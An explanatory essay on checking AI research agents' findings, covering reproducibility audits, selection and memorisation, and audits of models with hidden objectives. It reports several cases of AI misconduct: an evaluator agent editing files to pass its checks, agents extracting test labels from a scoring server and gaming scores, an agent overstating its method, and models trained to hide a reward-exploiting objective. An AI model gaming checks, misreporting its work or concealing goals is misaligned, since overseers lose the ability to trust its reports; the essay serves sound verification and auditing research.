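Bai and colleagues ask for a plan, the code and data, a walkthrough and a report. In *MechEvalAgent*, an earlier blog post, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) explain why they also want to see abandoned attempts. People usually present their research as a clean path from question to answer, while an agent records everything it tried, and the abandoned attempts help show whether it revised its ideas when the evidence went against them. Bai and colleagues' design is the best of the three for rerunning a whole study, but it doesn't require a link from each number to its source, so the checker has to find the sources.

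InterpAgent, the feature-explaining agent by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, keeps a more detailed record of a narrower kind of work. For each explanation of a feature, it stores the test prompts with the activations they produced, its scores, and the explanations it tried before. Readers can find weak points in this record that they couldn't see from the final label alone. For one feature, the agent replaced a label about technology and troubleshooting with one about informal French. In the published scores, another French explanation also ranked above the original label, even though the prompts that should have activated the feature under that explanation activated it less than the control prompts did.

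Cost is not a good reason to skip this kind of testing and record-keeping. With GPT-4o mini, a one-shot label took one call to the model, 7 seconds and $0.0002. InterpAgent took 13 calls, about three minutes and $0.006, so labeling 1,000 features with it would cost about $6.

The strength of the Chain-of-Evidence standard, which researchers at Google Cloud developed for agents that write entire papers, is that it links claims to evidence. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) divides claims into four types. A citation must lead to a real work that fits the paper's description of it, and a number must lead to a recorded output. A description of a method must lead to the code that implements it, and a conclusion must lead to the claims that support it. The agent, also called ScientistOne, links each sentence that contains a number to a line of the experiment log. A program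 then compares the number with that line and accepts a difference of up to 5%. Of 639 numbers in 15 papers, 627 matched, and most of the other 12 were not real errors. In one case, for example, the program had treated "80GB GPU" as an experimental result.

Meng and colleagues also audited 75 papers, 15 from ScientistOne and 15 from each of four other systems, on tasks such as scheduling database transactions. They reran the submitted code wherever the score didn't depend on the speed of the computer. The rerun matched the reported score in all 12 such papers by ScientistOne, but in only 5 of 12 for each of two rival systems. One rival's paper reported a score of 25.39, but its submitted code scored 22.79. The team traced the reported score to an ablation run of different code, a mismatch that anyone checking the claim link would notice.

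Rerunning the code would not have caught every false claim. One paper described a system with a compact encoding for conflicts and a fast approximate cost model, but the submitted code contained neither. The paper's reported score was still within about 3% of the rerun score. ScientistOne itself once described a simple routing rule as a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code never called one.

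These results probably overstate how well the standard would work in interpretability. Each task came with an official scoring program, but an interpretability agent usually writes its own measurement, which also needs checking. The Google team that built ScientistOne also designed the audit and adapted the rival systems to the tasks, and they concede that the adaptation may have put those systems at a disadvantage. They leave the checking of conclusions to future work, but readers of interpretability research most want to check conclusions, such as "this head carries the currency".

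Some interpretability agents have already been through a version of this test. Wang and colleagues asked Mechanist, Claude Code and another research agent to test claims from 16 interpretability papers, without giving them the papers or their code. Judges scored the experiments, partly on whether the written conclusions matched the recorded numbers. Mechanist did best across the nine topics, but the systems differ in too many ways to attribute this to its record-keeping.

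### Thirty research outputs put to the test

Bai and colleagues' reviewing agent, MechEvalAgent, assessed 30 research outputs. Ten were attempts by an agent to replicate a known result, ten were an agent's work on an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm, and ten were repositories that people had published.

MechEvalAgent consists of several instances of Claude Code, each with its own checklist of pass-or-fail items. For coherence, it checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the report justifies its choices and states its uncertainty. For reproducibility, one instance reruns the experiment from the plan and code in a fresh session, without access to the report, so it can't copy the expected answer. Another compares the two sets of results and allows a deviation of 5%. For generalisability, an instance has up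 to three attempts to find a new model or new data on which the finding holds, and one success is enough to pass. Bai and colleagues ran everything three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run.

The figure of over 90% for reproducibility failures sounds worse than it is because the reproducibility checklist also covers code quality. An output could fail for repeating a block of code, or for a crash that the agent fixed in the next step. Reproducibility failures in a stricter sense were less common, but some were serious. In one human-written project, a file for a main experiment was damaged and would not open.

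The coherence failures, which affected 80% of the outputs, are a better guide to how far to trust the reports. None of the 20 agent outputs gave adequate measures of uncertainty, while six of the ten human repositories did. One agent wrote that its results strongly supported a circuit for the two-name task, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it favoured the wrong name. In another output, ablating the circuit the agent called important did only 0.73 times as much damage as ablating a random one.

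Three people assessed the same outputs with the same checklists and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that the people had missed, mostly in reproducibility and generalisability, which take people longer to check. In one of the 20 failures that only people found, the agent being evaluated had presented a neuron's influence of +0.13 as an average over the full task, but the figure came from a single translation test. MechEvalAgent usually assessed an agent's output in under half an hour, a fraction of the time that people needed.

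MechEvalAgent agreed with the human judges on more than 80% of items. But the judges found only about three failures per output on a list of up to 23 items, so an evaluator that passed everything would also have agreed with them most of the time. A more informative result is that agreement fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. These weaker versions failed too many items, so a reviewer who can't run anything may reject sound work as well as accept bad work. An agent with a true finding therefore also benefits from handing over a complete package.

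The study's three judges all co-wrote the paper, and each output was assessed by only one of them, so it is unknown how often two people would have agreed. The same judges also rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's verdicts. Some of the 51 extra failures are matters of interpretation, since people agreed with MechEvalAgent on whether code was redundant in only 30–40% of cases.

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files. It also sometimes altered code that it was supposed to copy exactly. Anyone who uses an agent to rerun another agent's work should give it a read-only copy and compare its files with the originals afterwards.

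### How much deviation to accept

One replication task concerned how GPT-2 completes acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". The research agent identified a circuit and reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the full model's. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three of its runs. The difference is about 9% of the reported value, above the 5% limit. The item therefore failed, although the human judge had found nothing wrong.

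The check failed because of a single line of code that computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples. The agent's report didn't mention this limit, and MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the full set. The circuits from the two runs overlapped, and the circuit looked better on the full set, so the agent gained nothing by stopping at 20. Still, the failed check showed that the report misdescribed the experiment. The same check could also have exposed an agent that chose its stopping point to get a better result, which the next section discusses.

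The 0.72 is not evidence against the circuit itself. If each example contributes one pair of values, a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85, so 0.72 on more data is unsurprising. A package that included the selection rule and the confidence interval would have let a reader see this without running anything.

A fixed 5% limit is also somewhat arbitrary. Some researchers would report the square of the correlation, which rises from 0.44 to 0.52, making the same discrepancy 19%. Percentages mean even less for quantities near zero, because an effect that goes from 0.01 to 0.02 in the rerun has doubled but may still be noise.

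Meng and colleagues instead base the limit on how much the score varies between runs. They run the scoring program five times and accept the reported score if it differs from the average by no more than 1% or 3σ/|s̄|, whichever is larger, where s̄ is the average and σ the standard deviation of the five scores.

This works better for noisy experiments, but it can accept a false claim. Suppose the claim about head 7.5 is that ablation lowers the share of sums with the right currency to below 0.45, and the agent reports 0.43. The model's answers are partly random, and five reruns give 0.44, 0.45, 0.46, 0.47 and 0.48. The average is 0.46 and the standard deviation about 0.016, so the limit is 3 × 0.016 / 0.46, or about 10%. The reported value is 6.5% below the average, so it passes, even though the average contradicts the claim. The rule also allows larger discrepancies when an agent's experiments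 are noisier.

A checker has to compare the rerun with two things. Comparing it with the reported number shows whether the package describes what the agent did. If the data, seed and software are the same and nothing else is random, the two numbers should agree almost exactly, and the checker should look for the cause of any larger gap, even when the new result is better. If the experiment is random, the agent should state the expected spread in advance, based on its own repeated runs. Comparing the rerun with the threshold in the claim shows whether the finding still holds. The acronym result failed the first comparison, and the report gave no threshold for the second.

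### When the checker can't have the weights

Anyone can download GPT-2 or Gemma and rerun an experiment on it. But developers usually keep the weights of their most capable models private, and safety claims often matter most for these models. Even then, someone other than the agent and the team that deployed it has to rerun the experiment.

A separate team at the developer is the easiest choice of reviewer. It has full access and could catch most of the problems that MechEvalAgent found, such as missing scripts and undeclared subsets, but it shares the developer's interest in a good result. An outside reviewer could work on the developer's machines under a confidentiality agreement, where she could check the model's fingerprint, choose her own prompts and run the script herself. If she can't publish the evidence, everyone else has to rely on her judgement.

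Remote-access tools offer a third arrangement. NNsight, an open-source library, lets researchers write code that reads or overwrites a model's activations. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, runs this code on large models it hosts and returns the results. It serves models with public weights and mainly saves researchers the cost of hardware, but a developer could offer the same kind of access to a private model without sharing the weights.

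For many claims, the server wouldn't have to return any activations. To test the earlier claim about refusal, the checker would upload 400 new requests and the direction v, have the server remove v at layer 14, and receive only the answers. She would repeat this with 20 random directions. The developer could therefore allow ablation, patching and steering while limiting how much anyone can learn about the rest of the model. Probes are harder, because the checker must either receive the activations or train the probe on the server.

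The checker would still have to trust that the server runs the stated model and makes the change she asked for. She can partly test whether it makes the change by including interventions with an obvious result, such as setting a whole layer's output to zero, which should ruin the model's text. The developer can see her prompts once she submits them, so she shouldn't reuse them to test a later version of the model.

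With less access, fewer kinds of claim can be checked:

| What the checker receives | What she can check | What she has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Saved outputs and logs | Whether the reported figures follow from them | That the stated model produced the outputs |
| Saved activations | Associations, such as whether a probe predicts refusal | The source of the activations, and the effect of any intervention |
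| Ordinary use of the model | Its behaviour on new prompts, without any change inside it | Every claim about its internals |
| Remote interventions | Ablation, patching and steering on her own prompts | That the server runs the stated model and makes the requested change |

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its protocol for certifying research agents' findings. Anyone can replay the decision offline from a frozen record and get the same verdict every time, but producing fresh evidence requires the model and environment named in the registration. A replay can expose an arithmetic error or a verdict that doesn't follow from the data, but it can't reveal that a recorded number never came from the model.

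Researchers sometimes withhold details of an experiment even when the model's weights are public. In a safety example, InterpAgent found a direction linked to refusal in Gemma-2-2B-it, an open chat model, and steering against it made the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando withheld the feature's identifier and the full settings because they meant the example as an audit, not a way around the model's safeguards. Their code is public, so a reader could repeat the search but couldn't be sure of finding the same feature.

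An agent that audits safeguards will often produce findings like this. It can give the complete package to a named checker and publish only the claim, the checker's result and a fingerprint of the sealed files. If a dispute arises later, a second checker can open the package and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed it.

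## Fresh tests against selected and memorised results

A rerun repeats the agent's experiment on the agent's prompts, so it also repeats any luck that went into the result. Suppose an agent is looking for the part of a small model that carries a document's currency forward. It switches off 45 attention heads, one at a time, and applies a statistical test that a head with no real effect passes 5% of the time. None of the 45 heads has anything to do with currency, but one passes by chance. The agent submits it with the prompts, the script and the seed. The checker runs the script and gets the same figure, so the rerun doesn't expose the error.

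### The best of 45 tries

If the tries are independent, the chance that none of the 45 heads passes is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. The agent therefore has about a 90% chance of at least one false success, and will get 2.25 on average.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tries. Here that gives 0.05 / 45, or about 0.1%, and the chance of any false success across all 45 tries falls to just under 5%. The correction also works when the tries overlap, as they do when an agent runs one experiment with three metrics, three ablation methods and five sets of prompts, though it is then stricter than necessary. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect, so the agent needs about twice as many prompts to have the same chance of finding one.

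Selection also exaggerates results that are partly real. If 45 training runs differ only in their random seed and their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best run will score about 4.4 points above the mean on average.

The correction is reliable only if the count of tries, which comes from the agent's side, is accurate. A fresh test doesn't depend on that count. If the checker tests the reported head on prompts that she chose after the agent had finished, a worthless head has only a 5% chance of passing, regardless of the agent's other 44 tries. She still has to correct for the number of findings she tests, since about five out of 100 worthless ones would pass.

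### When the model already knows the answer

An agent can also produce a convincing result by remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines how people judge such agents, which is usually by whether they reproduce published findings. The researchers gave their Claude Opus 4.1 agent six circuits that people had already analysed, including the two-name circuit in GPT-2 Small and circuits for completing acronyms and tracking which object is in which box. For each task, the agent received 20 prompts and the list of components, and had to work out what each component does. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations, and use the logit lens, which translates a component's output into predictions of the next token.

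GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions. For comparison, the researchers had Claude explain a fixed set of results from the same kinds of experiment in a single pass. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. Its explanations matched the published ones about as often as the single-pass explanations did, and neither system matched them consistently.

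The comparison gave the agent no credit for testing its ideas, which the single-pass system couldn't do. For example, while studying a head that picks out the recipient of a gift, the agent wrote new prompts about companies to see whether the head responds only to people.

The published descriptions were also less reliable than an answer key should be. An earlier study had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, which attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that repeated the published label would therefore have scored better than one that reported its own results.

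Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the two-name circuit, without any tools or experiments, it named the original paper and listed heads by layer and number. The four induction heads it listed (heads that continue a repeated pattern) were exactly the published ones. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit. Claude didn't recognise the task about objects in boxes, but it guessed a mechanism much like the published one.

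A reviewer could not have learned this from the agent's reports. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the two-name task, and it rarely used the original paper's terms. Its explanations also contained errors, which made them look like honest work.

To find out whether the agent used its experiments, the researchers mixed the results with randomly shuffled ones. Both systems' accuracy stayed almost the same until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. A system that relied only on memory would not have been affected. The stable scores at lower levels are harder to interpret, because Claude may have relied on memory or may have recognised the pattern despite the noise.

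A reviewer can ask the agent's underlying model what it knows about a finding, in a separate session without tools. If the model recalls the finding, the agent's success is weak evidence that it can discover anything. But if the model doesn't recall it, that doesn't prove the model is working from evidence, as the guess about the boxes shows. A stricter test has the agent study a model that nobody has analysed, where a memorised list of head numbers would be wrong. Even then, the agent should get little credit for naming the general roles, since many of the same roles appear in the published circuits for both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M.

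### Swapping heads that are said to do the same job

The researchers also proposed a test that needs no published answer. An agent that explains a circuit usually groups the circuit's heads by function. If two heads do the same thing, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output.

Each attention head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it reads from (KQ) and another that determines what it passes on (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately between two heads, ran 40 prompts, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average for the two swaps:

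distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

They then scored each grouping with a standard measure called the silhouette. For each head, a is its average distance from the other heads in its own group, b is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group, and the score is (b − a) / max(a, b). A head with a = 0.10 and b = 0.25 scores 0.6. The score is negative when a head is closer to another group than to its own.

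| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Two names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Published groups always scored higher than random ones, and in four of the five tasks higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree better with the published groups. The score therefore reflects something real, but the published groups for coloured objects scored barely above zero. Either those groups are poor or the swaps miss what their heads have in common.

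A more basic limit is that the test checks the groups but not the agent's descriptions of them. Three heads could be perfectly interchangeable while the agent is wrong about what they do. The test also covers only attention heads, and a swap might look harmless because later heads compensate for it. The researchers call the test a proof of concept.

They suggest using the score to choose among several runs of the same agent, which brings back the problem of selection. On the acronym task, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, nearly twice the published grouping's score, but the agent's average was slightly below zero. Anyone who picks the best of 15 groupings should score it again on new prompts before relying on the 0.30.

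The swap is most useful to a checker as a way to test a prediction. If an agent writes that heads 9.6 and 9.9 do the same job, the checker can swap them on her own prompts, then swap each with a head from another group. If the claim is right, the first swap should cause a small change and the later swaps larger ones.

### Agents that optimised the test

Agents can run hundreds of experiments against a single score, which makes selection much worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured how severe this can be. They set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision, training a capable model with labels from a weaker one. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. Interpretability tools were one of several starting points, but one of the best methods used a probe on the strong model's activations.

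The score was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (trained model − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the weak teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80% and the trained model gets 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the same scores and reports that the work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

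The agents never saw the test labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues found four kinds of gaming:

- The agents found shortcuts in the data. In the maths task, the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In the coding task, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right.
- They wrote and ran tests on the code they were supposed to judge, which bypassed both the teacher and the student.
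- They trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score, and in an extreme case used it to train the next generation.
- They extracted test labels from the server. An agent would change one prediction, leave the rest alone and see whether the score rose. It did this for the five examples it was least sure of.

Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted any of the hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways. The same kind of incentive led the labelling agent to rarely run steering tests, which didn't raise its score.

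The 0.97 score was real, though. The researchers tried the two best methods on the maths and coding tasks, where they could tune the settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the best that people had achieved on coding. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse.

Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets, because methods that exploited shortcuts did well even on maths and coding test questions from a harder set or another source. For example, picking the most common answer works on most sets of maths problems.

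The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work in production. The researchers suspect they failed to get a clear enough signal from the larger model, and they tried only a simple way of asking it for its preferences.

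Later work gives some reason for optimism. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents improve a model on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general abilities. They report that the best methods generalised and significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Having to satisfy several measures probably makes it harder for an agent to exploit the quirks of any one.

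### Conclusions that fail although every number reproduces

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ruled out memorised answers by using the central questions of two unpublished papers. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. Neither question was about a circuit, but one was about a model's internal signals, and the agents worked much as interpretability agents do.

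The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented hardware, running hundreds of experiments and writing a single script that reproduced every result. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with ambitious claims and dropped them when the tests failed. Five times, a subagent misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time.

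The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper was about whether a model's personality traits can be controlled by changing its weights. The agent trained models to be formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical, and measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list of words typical of it. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, objected that a model trained on text typical of a trait will naturally use words typical of that trait, so the measure may be circular. He also thought the traits looked hand-picked and the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices".

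The other agent had to design a detector that uses a tabular-data model's internals to warn when new data will make the model's predictions worse. It tried a few internal signals, none of which worked, and concluded that such signals offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a "proof by example". The agent's fallback method, which doesn't use the internals, scored 0.76 on artificially altered data and 0.60 on data that had really changed, where guessing scores 0.5.

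Rerunning the script would not have exposed either problem. Fresh data exposed the weakness of the fallback method, but new prompts could not have shown that the word list was a poor measure of personality, which took someone who knew the subject. Automated reviewers had raised many of the same objections, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how good those reviewers are, since the reviewers might have rejected a sound paper too.

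The evidence covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate by itself. When they gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol with different software, its experiments were also too small and produced nothing new, although it registered its hypotheses and tested them on data that had actually changed.

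### Running a fresh test

Take the earlier claim that switching off head 7.5 lowers the share of sums with the right currency from 0.91 to below 0.45.

The checker saves a locked copy of the claim before she chooses her inputs. She writes or samples new documents that fall within the claim's stated scope, including layouts and currencies the agent didn't use, and never shows them to the agent. She also changes the intervention, for example from mean ablation to resample ablation.

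She has to choose the number of prompts in advance. With 200 prompts, a result of 0.30 would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so it would be clearly below the 0.45 threshold. If the true share were 0.43, she would need about 2,400 prompts to tell it apart from the threshold.

The agent gets one submission per set of test prompts, and the checker tells it only whether the claim passed. An exact score would give the agent something to optimise, as the label extraction shows. If the claim fails, the agent may submit a revised one, but the checker must use new prompts and count the attempt. With a 5% false-positive rate, three independent attempts have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false pass, so MechEvalAgent's rule of requiring one success in three attempts is lenient.

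She also counts the agent's attempts in the log and corrects its threshold to account for them. If the claim extends beyond one model, she tests it on a second. There is no reason to expect head 7.5 in another model to do the same job, so she has to search for the equivalent head. In a model with 144 heads, about seven would pass a 5% test by chance, so she should search with one half of her prompts and test the head she finds on the other half.

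| Step | What it costs | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the prediction first | A few minutes, and a nearly correct claim fails | A prediction so loose that almost any result fits it |
| Let the checker choose inputs and interventions | Hours of a person's time for each claim | A blind spot that the agent and the checker share |
| Limit submissions | An honest mistake, such as a wrong token position, uses up a chance | Selection that took place before the submission |
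| Count all attempts | About twice as many prompts when there were 45 tries | Attempts outside the log, and answers the model remembered |
| Use new kinds of prompt or a second model | More computing, and a new search for the matching component | A shortcut that works in both places, or a badly chosen measure |

A failure on a second model or a new kind of prompt is also ambiguous. It refutes the claim if the claim covered the new case, but otherwise it only shows a limit on where the finding holds.

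Few laboratories would have the resources to run all five steps on every finding. They can reserve the full procedure for claims that would change the judgement about a model's safety, and test a random sample of the rest. If an agent submits 100 findings and 20 chosen at random all pass, the share of the 100 that would fail the same test is probably below 14%. The agent must not know in advance which 20 the checker will pick.

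## Claims about goals that have been turned into checkable evidence

A reviewer judging a model's safety mostly wants to know what the model is trying to do and whether it is hiding that. Researchers have put some claims of this kind into a form that another person can test, most completely for a small network that plays a puzzle game.

### A plan that a probe can read and change

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether a network that had learned the game by trial and error planned ahead, even without a built-in model of the game or search procedure.

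Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 grid, so the researchers could probe one square at a time. They trained probes to predict, from a square's 32 numbers, the direction from which the player will next step onto the square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a plain-language summary of the work, reports that the probes scored above 0.8 for the player's moves and above 0.86 for the boxes, on a measure that weights the five answers equally and has a maximum of 1. Probes that saw only the board scored 0.2 and 0.25, so the network, rather than the probes, had done most of the predicting. When the researchers drew the answers for every square on one board, the answers formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths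 became more accurate when the network had to wait five moves before acting.

So far this is only an association, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the network uses these paths. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. To steer it onto the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and its vector for the correct direction where the long route begins, both at a strength of 1. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar length from probes with random weights.

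| Layer | Player rerouted | Same, random vectors | Box rerouted | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A checker with the network, the probes and the levels can rerun all of this. She can train new probes on new games, add the vectors herself, and count how often the network takes the long route. It would also be worth drawing new levels, because the 200 levels of each type are rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. She should try more random vectors too, because the researchers used five sets, and the sets' success rates for the player's route at layer 3 had a standard deviation of 38 points, so some sets must have worked fairly often.

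The experiment supports a claim about the network's plan, namely that the network represents where it will go and that changing this representation changes where it goes. It doesn't identify the network's final goal. After every successful intervention, the network still put all the boxes on their targets but took longer, so the interventions didn't change whatever makes it put them there.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, looked for something closer to a goal. They trained their own network with the same design and published it with their code. When they forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped, it usually produced a better one, so something in the network must rank some plans above others. But when they trained a probe to read the value the network assigned to each plan, they found no representation of that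 value.

Their interventions also worked less well. They used difficult levels instead of hand-built ones, and changed the activations only as far as needed to raise the probe's score to a fixed value α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h·p) · p/‖p‖²

In the study by Taufeeque and colleagues, editing the network's activations with the box probe changed its next move as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they counted a success in any of the three alternative directions that didn't obviously ruin the level. The probe for the player's moves, which had worked best for Bush and colleagues, succeeded in only 7.1%. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, since Bush and colleagues counted whole levels and Taufeeque and colleagues counted single moves. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest their effects were weaker because they edited only the current square, which left contradictory information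 in the others. They also doubt, with low confidence, that the network searches by comparing several plans, whereas Bush and colleagues think its method resembles a search from both ends of the route.

Sokoban is an unusually easy case because the network's layout matches the grid and the researchers could guess which concepts a planner would need. With a language model, an investigator usually has to find out which concepts to look for before she can build a probe.

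### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a practice audit in which one group of researchers gave a language model a secret objective and four other teams tried to discover it.

The objective concerned reward models, AI systems that grade a chatbot's answers during training in place of people. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that these mistakes were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They kept the other five for testing and introduced new mistakes at test time. The model exploited mistakes they had not trained it to exploit.

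This test makes the claim about an objective checkable. The only thing the 52 behaviours have in common is that the model believes they earn high marks. A model that had learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to act on a 48th mistake, but one that pursues high marks should. A checker could invent another mistake, describe it to the model and see whether the model's answers change.

At first the model readily disclosed what it was doing, so the researchers trained it not to reveal its reasons. They then gave it to the four teams, who knew nothing about its training. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the one without it failed.

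The successful teams could all point to the same decisive evidence, a small set of training documents that described the reward models' mistakes. Once they had found these, they could get the full list by reading them or by asking the model what it knew. They had noticed odd behaviour in several ways:

- They catalogued strange replies, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe.
- They asked the model to rate its own personality. It gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.
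- They wrote the opening of a secret planning note for the model to continue. It sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models.
- They looked for suspicious sparse autoencoder features.

The model's self-rating proves little, since its statements about itself may be false. The documents are better evidence because anyone can read them, but they only show what the model was taught, not that this is why it puts chocolate in recipes.

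The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model text about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which features became active, and found one linked to the documents about reward models. When Anthropic's researchers later ran an ordinary search of the training data for the same text, it found the documents equally well. The feature may therefore only have matched one text about misbehaving AI with others, rather than exposing undisclosed knowledge in the model, as it first seemed to.

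A second comparison was more favourable to the features. A search of the training data for an omelette recipe with chocolate returned only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote such a recipe were about reward models' mistakes, and switching these on and off showed that they were partly responsible for the chocolate. An evidence artifact could include this experiment, with the features, the prompts and the share of recipes containing chocolate in each condition. The experiment connects the documents to the behaviour, which neither the documents nor the conversations do alone.

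Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and adds that a real model's problems may not trace back to a small part of its training data.

### The same audit, run by an agent

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can start fresh every time. In 2025, Anthropic gave the same target model to an investigator agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

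Reviewers need the evidence behind each answer even more when there are many runs. If the runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one right answer about 75% of the time, but most of the ten reports would still be wrong. A reviewer who saw only the ten conclusions couldn't tell which one was right.

In one published example, on a different quirk, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the target model recommended bottled water too often. It then asked the model questions and observed this behavior. The agent used the internal evidence only to decide what to ask, so a reader who doesn't trust the interpretability tool can ask the same questions.

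The researchers found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to success. They used this game to develop the agent as well as to test it, so they warn that the results may be unrepresentative.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a later version of the audit with the same kind of target. Agents could read the descriptions that natural language autoencoders write of a model's activations, and they could succeed without the training data. MindStudio, a software company, reports second-hand in *An NLA-Equipped Auditor Found Hidden Model Motivations 12–15% of the Time* that agents succeeded in 12–15% of runs with the descriptions and under 3% without them. If these figures are right, internal tools can partly replace the data that three of the human teams relied on, though most runs still fail.

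### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

Testing a method on one model can't show whether it works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is praising everything that Anthropic researchers show the model while treating other people normally. Others include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, criticising specific laws on AI, and faking solutions to impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results.

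All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers trained each one to have one of 14 behaviours, using either conversations that displayed the behaviour or documents that described it. They then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. There is one model for each combination of behaviour and training methods, for a total of 56.

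The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most tests it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to reduce its findings to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model compared these with the known answer, and the run counted as a success if at least one matched. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of target model and tools.

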